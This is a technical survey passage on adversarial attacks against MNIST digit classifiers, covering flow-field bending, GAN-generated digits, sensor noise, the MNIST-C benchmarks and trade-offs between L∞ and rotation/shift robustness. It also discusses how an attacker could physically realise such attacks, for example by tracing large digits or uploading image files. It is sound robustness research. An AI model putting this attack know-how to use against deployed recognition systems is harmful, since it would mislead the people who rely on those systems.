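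A writer could imitate many of these changes, such as a thicker line, a narrower digit or a bent top stroke. Wang and colleagues also found that more than 70% of the changes they developed on a single image fooled the classifier on about a fifth of the other images of the same digit. Someone could therefore learn one unusual way of writing a 7 and reuse it, without calculating a new change each time. But the experiments used decoded image files, so they don't show how well a handwritten imitation would work.

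Changing one property of an image and nothing else is still difficult, even with newer image editors. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) edits images with diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. It reports a trade-off between controlling the chosen property precisely and preserving the identity of what the image shows.

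### Bending strokes

Xiao and colleagues' attack, stAdv, moves each pixel separately by a small amount. For each pixel i of the new image, a vector (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) specifies where in the original to look up its value, using the same bilinear interpolation as the rotation attack. Together, the vectors form a flow field. For an MNIST image, the attacker can adjust 2 × 784 = 1,568 numbers, compared with three for rotation and translation.

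With so much freedom, the attack could scramble the digit completely. Xiao and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on differences between neighbouring vectors. They look for the flow field f that minimizes

L_adv(f) + τ · L_flow(f)

with τ = 0.05. The first term is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class, cut off at zero once the target has won. The second is

L_flow(f) = Σ √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²)

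summed over all pixels p and their immediate neighbours q.

The penalty depends on how unevenly the pixels move, not how far. Shifting the whole digit by 3 pixels adds no penalty because all the vectors are equal. If a 5×5 patch moves by one pixel while the rest stays still, 20 pairs of neighbours move differently. The sum counts each pair twice, so L_flow is 40 and the weighted penalty is 2. Rotating the entire image by 30° makes every pair of neighbours differ by about 0.52 pixels, which gives a weighted penalty of about 78. The attack therefore tends to use small local bends rather than a large tilt. When Xiao and colleagues plotted the flow field that made the network classify a 0 as a 2, most of the movement was along the edges of the stroke.

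The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient of this sum. Gradient search works extremely well here, unlike on rotations and shifts. This difference fits Engstrom and colleagues' suspicion that the earlier search got stuck because it had only three settings to adjust.

Xiao and colleagues tested three convolutional networks, first with ordinary training and then with three kinds of adversarial training, which used FGSM, attacks made on several networks (ensemble training), and PGD. The table gives the attack's success rates. For the ordinary networks, these are targeted successes, meaning that the network output the wrong digit the attacker had chosen.

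| Network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 98.58% | 99.95% | 32.62% | 48.07% | 48.38% |
| B | 98.94% | 99.98% | 50.17% | 46.14% | 49.82% |
| C | 99.11% | 100.00% | 30.44% | 28.82% | 28.13% |

Adversarial training lowered the success rate to between 28% and 50%, even though the networks had trained only on pixel-norm attacks. This protection may be weaker than it appears, because the paper's wording suggests that Xiao and colleagues made the bent digits using the ordinary networks and then tested the defended networks on them. An attacker who used the defended network's own gradients would probably succeed more often.

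The researchers tested a second defence, which averaged each pixel with its eight neighbours. This restored accuracy on the bent digits to between 59% and 80%, but when they included the averaging step in the network they attacked, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

For digits, the claim that people still see the original class is based on the researchers' own inspection. Their study with 93 online workers used 600 ImageNet-style photographs, not digits. The workers saw an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered version in 47% of trials, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Because the workers judged realism and not what the picture showed, even a similar study with digits would not have confirmed the digits' labels.

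A person with a pen can bend a stroke, but would struggle to reproduce a particular flow field. In a digit 10 mm tall, moving an edge by half a pixel means moving it by 0.25 mm, and the attack may depend on many such movements in different directions. Writing larger would make this easier if the software accepts large digits and shrinks them to the standard box. In a digit 10 cm tall, half a pixel becomes 2.5 mm, which a careful person could trace from a printed template. Forms and envelopes rarely have room for digits that large, so stAdv is mainly a threat from attackers who can upload an image file.

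### Digits drawn from scratch

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and the classifier assign to different classes, whether or not it is close to an image in the dataset. Under this definition, an attacker who has to write a 4 doesn't need to start from an existing 4.

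To produce such images, they trained a generative adversarial network on all of MNIST. A generator g(z, y) turns a list of random numbers z and a class y into an image, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. An auxiliary classifier c also learns to recognize the class, which leads the generator to draw the digit that y specifies.

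The attack leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts z. To make an image of class y that the attacked classifier f assigns to class t, it minimizes

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, y))

L₁ = average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y))

L₀ is small when the attacked classifier gives the wrong class t a high probability. L₁ keeps z near a random starting point z⁰ by penalizing any number in z that moves more than ε = 0.1 from its initial value. Different starting points then lead to different digits, whereas without L₁ the search might keep producing the same one. L₂ is small when the auxiliary classifier still recognizes the intended class. If the search fails after a fixed number of steps, it restarts from a new z⁰.

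On MNIST, Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 0, which removes the third term. The attack relied entirely on the generator to draw the intended digit, so human judges had to identify the images where it drew something else.

Five crowd workers labelled each image or marked it as showing no digit, and the majority vote decided its class. In a trial on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the stored labels. All five workers agreed on only about half of the generated digits. The 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required is stricter than a majority of three out of five and would have produced lower success rates.

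Song and colleagues first attacked two networks with certified defences, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. For many images in the dataset, these defences come with a proof that no L∞ change of up to 0.1 can alter the classifier's answer. The proofs limit the success rate of such attacks to 35.0% on the first network and 5.8% on the second. For each network, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 misclassified images of each digit. The table shows the share of these images that people assigned to the intended class.

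| Intended digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' network | Kolter and Wong's network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| All | 86.6% | 88.8% |

The 88.8% can't be compared directly with the 5.8% limit, which is the maximum share of dataset images that an attacker could turn into errors. Of the generated images that fool the classifier, 88.8% show the intended digit. This figure doesn't measure how often the search fails and has to start again.

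The certificates also remain valid, as Song and colleagues stress, because they cover only small neighbourhoods of known images. A generated 4 that fools the classifier must lie outside the neighbourhood of every certified 4.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) describe a later attack of the same kind in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They picked ten generated digits that looked similar to the training set and searched for the training image nearest to each. The smallest L∞ distance they report is 0.838, more than eight times the certified bound.

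The rate for the digit 1 is much lower than for the others, and Song and colleagues don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a 1 is usually a single stroke, which leaves few ways to change it without losing the 1. A bar at the top makes it a 7, and a strong bend or a break may leave no recognizable digit. The 7, which is nearly as simple, has the second-lowest rate for both networks. Without the 1s, the overall rates would be about 91% and 92%.

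Song and colleagues also made targeted attacks on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with 100 images for each pair of intended digit and wrong answer. People confirmed the intended digit for 85.2% of the images. The researchers then tested other classifiers on the confirmed images, and an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture got 95.1% of them right. Most of these digits therefore exploit weaknesses of the particular network used in the search, rather than being difficult in general. An attacker without that network's weights would do much worse with this method.

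In a pilot study for *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) asked ten people whether adversarial digits from several methods made sense as digits. The ten judges, who accepted 85.9% of the digits made with Song and colleagues' method, closely matched the original figures. The match may be partly luck, because the study was small and asked a different question.

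Dunn and colleagues changed the generator instead of searching for a suitable z. They first trained it to draw realistic digits, then continued training with an added reward for fooling the target classifier. They separated the two stages because training for both goals from the start pulled the weights in nearly opposite directions. Against Kolter and Wong's network, people confirmed the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled it. Without the added training, fewer images fooled the network, and people confirmed the intended digit in only 66% of those. The tuned generator produces each digit in one pass, while Song and colleagues' search takes 100 to 500 steps.

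Of these attacks, generated digits come closest to the freedom a person has when addressing an envelope by hand. Someone could copy a generated digit's general shape with a pen, including its proportions and how its strokes meet. The copy would not reproduce the exact grey values along the edges, and none of these studies scanned handwritten copies to see whether they still fooled the classifier. Generated digits also look slightly less plausible than real ones. When Song and colleagues showed people a generated digit next to a real one, people picked out the generated digit in 77% to 78% of pairs, though a clerk who sees only the finished envelope would not have a real digit for comparison.

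## Noise and other image corruptions

A bad scan can change the value of every pixel while leaving each stroke in its place. "Noise" is the usual word for such changes, but research on adversarial examples uses it for three different things:

- Random noise is whatever the sensor happens to add.
- Worst-of-k noise is the most harmful of k random draws, such as ten scans of the same page.
- Optimised noise is the pixel-by-pixel pattern that FGSM or PGD computes for a particular network.

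A scanner or camera can plausibly produce random or worst-of-k noise, but not optimised noise.

### Gaussian, shot and impulse noise

Let xᵢ be the value of pixel i, from 0 to 1, and let clip(·) cut off anything outside that range. The most common models of sensor noise are:

Gaussian: x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + σ·nᵢ), with nᵢ drawn from a standard normal distribution

Shot: x′ᵢ = clip(kᵢ / λ), with kᵢ drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ·xᵢ

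Impulse: x′ᵢ = 0 or 1, with probability p/2 each, and otherwise x′ᵢ = xᵢ

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) attributes Gaussian noise to sensors and amplifiers, and impulse noise to dead pixels and bit errors. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete photons, as explained in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C set of corrupted photographs. For example, if a pixel at full brightness receives 15 photons on average (λ = 15), the standard deviation is about 4.

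The shot noise formula leaves pixels with the value 0 unchanged. MNIST stores ink as bright and the background as 0, so simulated shot noise changes only the strokes. On a real page, the paper is brighter than the ink, so shot noise would mostly affect the background.

### Why random noise needs more energy

Suppose a linear classifier scores the correct digit above its closest rival by a margin g = w·x + b. Adding noise n to the image x changes the margin by w·n. The smallest noise that erases this margin points directly opposite to w and has length r = g/‖w‖.

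Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√784 = 28σ on an MNIST image, but its direction is random, so most of its effects cancel out and the change in the lead has a standard deviation of only σ‖w‖. Random noise must therefore be about 28 times as long as optimised noise to have a similar effect. Energy, the sum of the squared pixel changes, grows with the square of the length, so random noise needs about 784 times as much energy.

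Scanning the page repeatedly helps an attacker only slightly. The worst of 10 scans reduces the lead by 1.5σ‖w‖ on average, and the worst of 1,000 by 3.2σ‖w‖. Optimised noise with the same energy reduces it by 28σ‖w‖.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this √d gap for linear classifiers, where d is the number of pixels. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend it to classifiers whose boundaries between classes curve only slightly. They also show that an attacker who can mix m random patterns in any proportion needs noise about √(d/m) times as long as fully optimised noise. They tested this on MNIST with a LeNet network. With about 8 patterns, the formula predicts a factor of 10, compared with 28 for purely random noise, and the measured factor was 5% higher than predicted on average.

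A low error rate in random noise can therefore hide a serious weakness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the exact relation for a linear classifier:

r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here μ is the error rate in Gaussian noise around an image, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classifier makes errors on 1% of noisy versions at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of 0.23 from the original image. The noisy versions of an MNIST image are about 2.8 from the original, 12 times as far. Ford and colleagues use a geometric theorem to show that, for decision boundaries of any shape, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error.

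### The gap measured on MNIST

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) measured how much noise it takes to make a network misclassify each digit. For black and white specks (impulse noise), they counted the changed pixels. Their optimised version, the pointwise attack, adds random specks until the network makes an error. It then restores the pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration if the answer stays wrong.

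| Network and type of change | Median size, random noise | Median size, best attack | Accuracy within limit, random noise | Accuracy within limit, best attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, L2 (limit 1.5) | 5.2 | 1.1 | 96% | 8% |
| Ordinary, pixels changed (limit 12) | 44 | 9 | 91% | 19% |
| PGD-trained, L2 (limit 1.5) | 5.4 | 1.4 | 96% | 35% |
| PGD-trained, pixels changed (limit 12) | 13.5 | 4 | 56% | 0% |

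For the ordinary network, Gaussian noise needs 4.7 times the length of the best L2 attack, or about 22 times the energy. The linear estimate is 28 times the length, or 784 times the energy. That estimate can't hold at this scale, because the best attack has a length of 1.1 and the noise would need a length of about 31, while changing all 784 pixels from one extreme to the other gives only 28. Clipping and the curvature of the network's boundaries must therefore matter too.

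An attacker can also optimise the type of noise without choosing individual pixels. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to find the most harmful noise distribution, with each pixel's noise drawn independently. On ImageNet photographs, the median L2 size of the noise needed to cause an error was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 16.2 for the learned noise. Choosing among scanner settings gives an attacker much cruder control, since no scanner offers arbitrary noise distributions.

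### MNIST-C

MNIST-C (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is the standard benchmark for noise and other corruptions of digits. Mu and Gilmer chose its 15 corruptions from 31 candidates by four criteria. Each corruption had to lower the accuracy of networks, leave the digit readable, and resemble something a system might encounter in practice. The set as a whole had to be broad, without several corruptions that look alike or cause the same errors.

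| Origin | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Camera or scanner | Shot noise, impulse noise, motion blur, shear, scale, rotation, translation |
| Surroundings | Brightness, fog, glass blur (shuffles nearby pixels), stripe (inverts a vertical band) |
| Changes to the object | Spatter, dotted line, zigzag line, Canny edges (keeps only the outlines of strokes) |

Mu and Gilmer gave each corruption one fixed severity, high enough to cause errors but low enough that they could still read the digits when they inspected them. The corruptions don't depend on the network under test, so every network receives the same images. However, the researchers chose corruptions and severities that exposed weaknesses in convolutional networks. They left out 16 corruptions, including "pessimal noise", a Gaussian noise whose correlations between pixels they had optimised against a network.

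They tested six classifiers, none of them trained on the corruptions. The plain network is an ordinary convolutional network. PGD-A follows the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. PGD-B and GAN share another design, but PGD-B was trained against PGD and GAN against attacks from a generator network. The capsule network uses groups of neurons to represent parts of an image. ABS, by Schott and colleagues, is a version of Binary-ABS that keeps the grey values.

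| Accuracy (%) | Plain | Capsule | ABS | PGD-A | PGD-B | GAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 99.22 | 99.39 | 98.99 | 98.40 | 98.45 | 98.93 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.27 | 97.34 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.38 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 85.45 | 97.10 | 57.47 | 55.72 | 50.26 |
| Glass blur | 94.01 | 93.54 | 90.63 | 93.93 | 94.19 | 94.74 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 90.58 | 82.45 | 93.53 | 92.42 | 92.95 |
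| Shear | 97.68 | 98.37 | 97.50 | 97.02 | 97.36 | 97.39 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 96.26 | 86.19 | 85.93 | 91.91 | 92.30 |
| Rotation | 93.73 | 93.51 | 91.66 | 91.51 | 91.45 | 92.52 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 19.67 | 98.08 | 44.64 | 10.36 | 31.03 |
| Translation | 56.33 | 63.73 | 50.24 | 53.75 | 60.36 | 58.88 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 30.30 | 24.39 | 62.54 | 80.20 | 76.31 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 16.31 | 52.14 | 65.21 | 50.08 | 62.31 |
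| Spatter | 97.76 | 98.13 | 95.20 | 96.00 | 95.57 | 95.96 |
| Dotted line | 98.09 | 95.74 | 98.46 | 93.15 | 88.92 | 91.55 |
| Zigzag line | 91.79 | 83.83 | 96.19 | 70.09 | 76.00 | 82.07 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 78.47 | 62.81 | 79.76 | 80.54 | 82.62 |
| Published mean | 91.21 | 77.60 | 82.46 | 80.06 | 78.86 | 81.14 |

The published means include the clean images. Over the 15 corruptions alone, the plain network's mean accuracy is 90.68%. Translation and Canny edges cause more than half of its errors, while the two kinds of noise lower its accuracy by only 1 and 4 points.

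All five alternatives have lower mean accuracy than the plain network. The three adversarially trained networks handle shot noise well but drop to between 50% and 58% under impulse noise. Brightness reduces PGD-A to 44.64% and PGD-B to 10.36%, about the level of guessing. Mu and Gilmer link such failures to the way L∞-trained MNIST networks treat each pixel as black or white depending on whether its value is above about 0.5.

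Mu and Gilmer also report the relative mean corruption error. For each corruption, they divide the accuracy a classifier loses by the accuracy the plain network loses, then average the ratios. PGD-B scores 579%, against 100% for the plain network. More than half of that score comes from brightness, where PGD-B loses 88 points and the plain network only 1.9. The measure exaggerates differences on corruptions that hardly affect the plain network, so the accuracies are easier to interpret.

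Rusak and colleagues ran the same benchmark on other networks, comparing each special training method with ordinary training on the same network design. Their averages exclude clean images.

| Training method (ordinary → special) | Mean | Impulse noise | Brightness | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, L∞ | 86.9% → 75.6% | 96% → 55% | 88% → 27% | 57% → 53% |
| Certified training | 74.3% → 68.6% | 91% → 65% | 34% → 11% | 45% → 40% |
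| Adversarial training, L2 | 89.8% → 87.0% | 96% → 97% | 95% → 72% | 61% → 55% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 86.9% → 92.4% | 96% → 99% | 88% → 98% | 57% → 56% |

L∞ training did harm here too, but L2 training did much less. Training on Gaussian noise, which isn't one of the 15 corruptions, raised mean accuracy across them by 5.5 points. Half of that gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%, while accuracy on translation didn't improve. The ordinary networks had clean accuracies between 98.8% and 99.5%, but their mean accuracies on the corruptions ranged from 74.3% to 89.8%, so one ordinary network is a weak baseline for judging a defence.

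### Average case and worst case

MNIST-C measures average-case accuracy, which is the share of random draws that the network classifies correctly, averaged over images. Accuracy under attack is worst-case, because an attack succeeds if the network misclassifies any version of the image that the attacker can try.

MNIST-C contains one version of each image per corruption, and these versions were not selected to fool the network, so error rates on MNIST-C are not attack success rates. If an attacker could choose the most effective of the 15 corrupted versions for each digit, the plain network would misclassify at least 43.67% of the test images, because translation alone causes that many errors. The published mean implies an error of only 8.79%.

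If an attacker could choose only between the shot-noise and impulse-noise versions of each image, the error rate would be between 4.80% and 6.54%, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap. But a real attacker could also scan the digit again to get a new draw of noise. As with rotation, the benefit of more tries depends on how much the failures cluster in certain images. If the same 4.80% of digits fail in every draw of impulse noise, ten draws gain nothing over one. If every digit instead has an independent 4.80% chance of failing in each draw, an attacker with ten draws succeeds on about 39% of digits. A benchmark with one draw per image can't distinguish these cases.

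Accuracy depends on how severe the changes are as well as on whether an attacker searches for the worst one. Engstrom and colleagues' network kept 89.80% accuracy under a search over shifts of up to 3 pixels, far above the 56.33% that Mu and Gilmer's plain network achieved on translated digits without any search. Either the MNIST-C shifts are larger or Mu and Gilmer's network is more sensitive to shifts. Worst-case accuracy can be relied on to be lower than average-case accuracy only when both are measured on the same network and over the same range of changes.

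### Results from 2026

Recent papers still use these corruptions, but not always the same data. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) tests a classifier that compares the activity of a fixed random network with a learned template for each digit. It uses a different dataset also called "MNIST-C", made by applying the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to MNIST at five severities. This dataset includes snow, frost and JPEG compression but no rotation or translation. The classifier has a relative mean corruption error of 34.1%, against 99.9% for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network.

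These percentages can't be compared with those of Mu and Gilmer because the images and the reference network differ. The measure also subtracts each classifier's clean error, which is 11.7% for Zhang's method and 0.9% for ResNet-18. A classifier that already makes many errors on clean digits can therefore score well by making few additional ones.

Cohen and Gilmore's method adjusts each neuron's output according to the activity of neighbouring positions in the layer below, using a fixed rule based on Conway's Game of Life. It improved accuracy under noise absent from training but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. They generated their own noisy digits, with nine severities of Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, because no existing dataset ranged from clean images to pure noise. They checked their procedure against the original MNIST-C and obtained the same results.

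In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) tested nine networks on corrupted handwritten Tamil characters from 156 classes. The networks' clean accuracies, all between 95.7% and 97.9%, were almost useless for predicting which would fail. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 30 on the 0–255 scale, ConvNeXt, the most robust network, kept an accuracy of 97.81%, while MnasNet fell from 97.11% to 0.66%, about chance level.

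Impulse noise was hard for all nine, with accuracies between 5.7% and 22.9% averaged over five severities. This is partly because it adds a lot of energy. At the middle severity, it replaces 12% of the pixels. If the images are nearly black and white, about half of those pixels flip completely, which adds more than four times the energy of Gaussian noise with σ = 30.

The benchmark also includes stroke thinning, which reduces each character to a skeleton and redraws it with a chosen width. Thinning lowered the networks' scores by only 0.8 to 2.3 points on average. Like the noise results, these are average-case figures, because Preethi and colleagues did not search for the stroke width most likely to make a network misclassify each character.

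## How transformation attacks compare with pixel-norm attacks

A pixel-norm attack limits how much the pixel values may change, while a transformation attack limits how far the attacker may move or reshape the whole image. The table compares PGD with the rotation and translation attack of Engstrom and colleagues on MNIST.

| | Pixel-norm attack | Rotation and translation attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
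| Usual limit | No pixel changes by more than 0.3 | 30° and 3 pixels |
| L∞ distance from the original | At most 0.3 | Often close to 1 |
| Free parameters | 784 | 3 |
| Best search | Following the gradient | Trying a grid of settings |
| Model access | The weights, a similar network, or many queries | The predicted class |
| Realizability | Needs control of the image file | A tilted page or an off-centre crop, unless preprocessing corrects it |

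Most of these differences follow from the number of free parameters. An attacker can try each rotation and shift in a list, but needs guidance, usually from the gradient, to choose 784 pixel values. Pixel-norm attacks can also work without access to the model's weights. Schott and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, but each new image it tries has to be based on the previous predictions.

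### How far a shifted stroke lies from the original

When a solid vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall shifts 3 pixels to the right, the 40 pixels it leaves go from full ink to blank and the 40 it reaches go from blank to full ink, so 80 pixels change by 1. The table compares the resulting distances with limits from two MNIST studies, one by Schott and colleagues and the other *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019). The table also includes the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes.

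| Norm | Stroke shifted by 3 pixels | Limit on MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 80 | 12 |
| L1 | 80 | 10 |
| L2 | √80, or about 8.9 | 1.5 or 2 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.3 |

A person can still read the digit after the shift, but the shift exceeds these limits by a factor of three to eight. If the stroke moves by a fraction *a* of a pixel, interpolation changes one column on each side by *a*. The L∞ distance is then *a*, so the bound of 0.3 allows a shift of 0.3 pixels, or 0.15 mm in a digit 10 mm tall.

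An attack within the L∞ bound can move an image almost as far in L2 distance as shifting the stroke does. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. The bound still rules out the shift, because it limits the change to each pixel to 0.3 and the shift concentrates its change in 80 pixels.

Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, describe the pixel-norm search space as dense and narrow, and the space of colour transformations as sparser but broader. A transformation can take an image a long way from the original, but it can't reach most of the images nearby. Their attack on colour images replaces each pixel p, a list of three colour values, with

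p′ = A·p + b

The same 12 numbers in A and b apply to the whole image. The attacker gains freedom by dividing the image into segments and choosing a separate A and b for each. If every pixel is its own segment, the attack can change each pixel independently, as a pixel-norm attack does. The number of segments therefore determines where an attack falls between the two families.

### L∞ training and small rotations

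Engstrom and colleagues tested on MNIST whether a network trained against PGD also resists rotations and shifts, as it should if robustness were a general property. They compared a network trained on L∞ attacks with the ordinarily trained network from their main experiment.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, L∞ training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.31% | 98.65% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 88.02% |
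| Gradient search | 79.84% | 81.23% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 51.18% |
| Grid search, rotation only | 70.98% | 72.03% |
| Grid search, shift only | 89.80% | 34.13% |
| Grid search, both | 26.02% | 1.20% |

L∞ training made almost no difference under rotation alone. Under shifts alone, the L∞-trained network did far worse than the other network, and the full grid fooled it on nearly every image. The gradient search gives the opposite ranking, with the L∞-trained network slightly ahead, so someone who used only that search would have concluded that L∞ training helps a little.

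The experiment clearly shows that L∞ training doesn't protect against rotations and shifts. It gives weaker evidence that this training makes a network more vulnerable to them, because it compares only one network of each kind, and ordinarily trained networks differ greatly in how well they withstand a grid search.

Robustness to rotations and shifts doesn't carry over to pixel-norm attacks either. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on rotated and shifted digits, choosing the worst of ten random settings for each image. It kept 94.6% accuracy when they tried all small rotations and shifts, but 0% under L∞ attacks with ε = 0.3.

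### Thresholding

Because MNIST images are nearly black and white, a classifier can easily gain L∞ robustness by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before processing the image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 or lower an inked one to 0.7, but rounding undoes both changes. Only the 6% in the middle, about 47 pixels, can be moved across 0.5.

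Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding step to a network without adversarial training. Its error rate under repeated small FGSM steps was at most 11.4%, similar to that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Schott and colleagues also found that PGD training was not much better than rounding, though their figures are mixed. The median size of the smallest successful L∞ change was 0.34 for both networks, but at ε = 0.3 the rounding network kept only 64% accuracy against their full set of attacks, while the PGD-trained one kept 88%. Rounding therefore explains much, but not all, of the PGD-trained network's robustness.

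PGD training leads networks to a similar solution without any instruction to round. When Tramèr and Boneh examined the first layer of such a network, they found that all but three of its filters had very small weights. Each of the three had a single large weight, so it responded to one pixel value x at a time and computed one of two functions:

z = max(0, α·(x − 0.3)) or z = max(0, α·(x − 0.7))

A blank pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 still gives z = 0. An inked pixel lowered to 0.7 still activates the first kind of filter, though less strongly.

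This account predicts that the network should be vulnerable to changes of more than 0.3 in a single pixel, and Schott and colleagues fooled the PGD-trained network by changing fewer pixels than they needed to fool an ordinary network. It also predicts that brightening the whole image should cause errors, as it did for adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C.

Gradient attacks under other norms should underestimate the network's vulnerability, an effect called gradient masking. The three filters have zero slope below 0.3, so the gradient gives little indication of which blank pixels to brighten. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked an L∞-trained network with L2 changes of up to 2, its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients.

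The account predicts no protection against shifts, because a shift by a whole number of pixels moves full-strength ink to new places, and thresholding the image before or after the shift gives the same result. But this doesn't explain why the L∞-trained network did so much worse than the ordinary one. The effect may depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with many intermediate pixel values, Engstrom and colleagues measured 66.17% accuracy under shifts with ordinary training and 59.02% with L∞ training. That 7-point gap is smaller than the difference in clean accuracy between the two networks.

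### A trade-off between the two kinds of robustness

Tramèr and Boneh offer a possible reason for the extra harm, using a simplified problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An image has one strong pixel, x₀, whose value is usually close to y. It also has d weak pixels, each with a mean of yη and a standard deviation of 1, where η is very small. A classifier can read the strong pixel or average the weak ones, and each method fails against a different attack:

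- An L∞ change of 2η moves the mean of every weak pixel from yη to −yη, so their average points to the wrong class. It barely affects the strong pixel.
- A shift moves the strong pixel to one of N positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the others. It leaves the average of the weak pixels almost unchanged.

They prove that every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), which is close to the error rate of random guessing when N is large. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. If digit classifiers behave similarly, L∞ training would make a network rely more on strong pixels in fixed places, and shifts would then cause more errors.

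The compromise is much better on real digits. Tramèr and Boneh also trained a network on both attacks, using whichever attack raised the loss more on each image. The table gives accuracies on 1,000 test images. In the last column, the attacker can choose between the two attacks for each image.

| Training | L∞, ε = 0.3 | Rotation and shift | Either attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
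| L∞ only | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rotation and shift only | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Both | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

Without a trade-off, one network could have reached 91.4% in the last column, so the trade-off lowers that figure by 7.6 percentage points. The same digits tend to survive both attacks. If the failures were independent, only about 77% of the images would survive an attacker who could choose either attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the type of change.

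### Combined attacks

Someone who controls the image file can combine attacks. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20° and then ran the repeated FGSM attack on them with ε = 0.3. They tested the rounding network and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Rotation alone caused errors on fewer than 5% of the images. After both steps, the two networks had only 65% accuracy, which fell below 50% when they also flipped five random pixels in each image.

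If the separate losses for the rounding network simply added up (less than 5 points for rotation and at most 11.4 for the pixel attack), accuracy would be about 84%. Interpolation may explain why the combined attack lowers it further. The 2-pixel stroke from the earlier example has no grey pixels, but shifting it by half a pixel produces 40 pixels with a value of 0.5, and a change of 0.3 can push any of these across the threshold. Rotation also creates grey edges, which gives the pixel attack more pixels it can push across. Flipping a pixel moves it across the threshold even without interpolation.

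Engstrom and colleagues found a roughly additive effect when they combined PGD with random or grid-searched rotations and shifts. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 65% figure comes from one angle and one value of ε, and both networks in that test depend on thresholds.

The attacker can also combine the two kinds of change without enlarging the total budget. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use a share β of the rotation and shift limits and a share 1 − β of the pixel-change limit, ε. With β = 0.5, the attacker can rotate a digit by up to 15°, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and change each pixel by up to 0.15. The network trained on both attacks had 83.8% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of them, but 62.6% against mixtures.

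On CIFAR-10, mixing attacks from two pixel norms lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, whereas mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. For a linear classifier, combining half of one pixel change with half of another has exactly the average of their separate effects, so the mixture can't be more effective than the better of the two.

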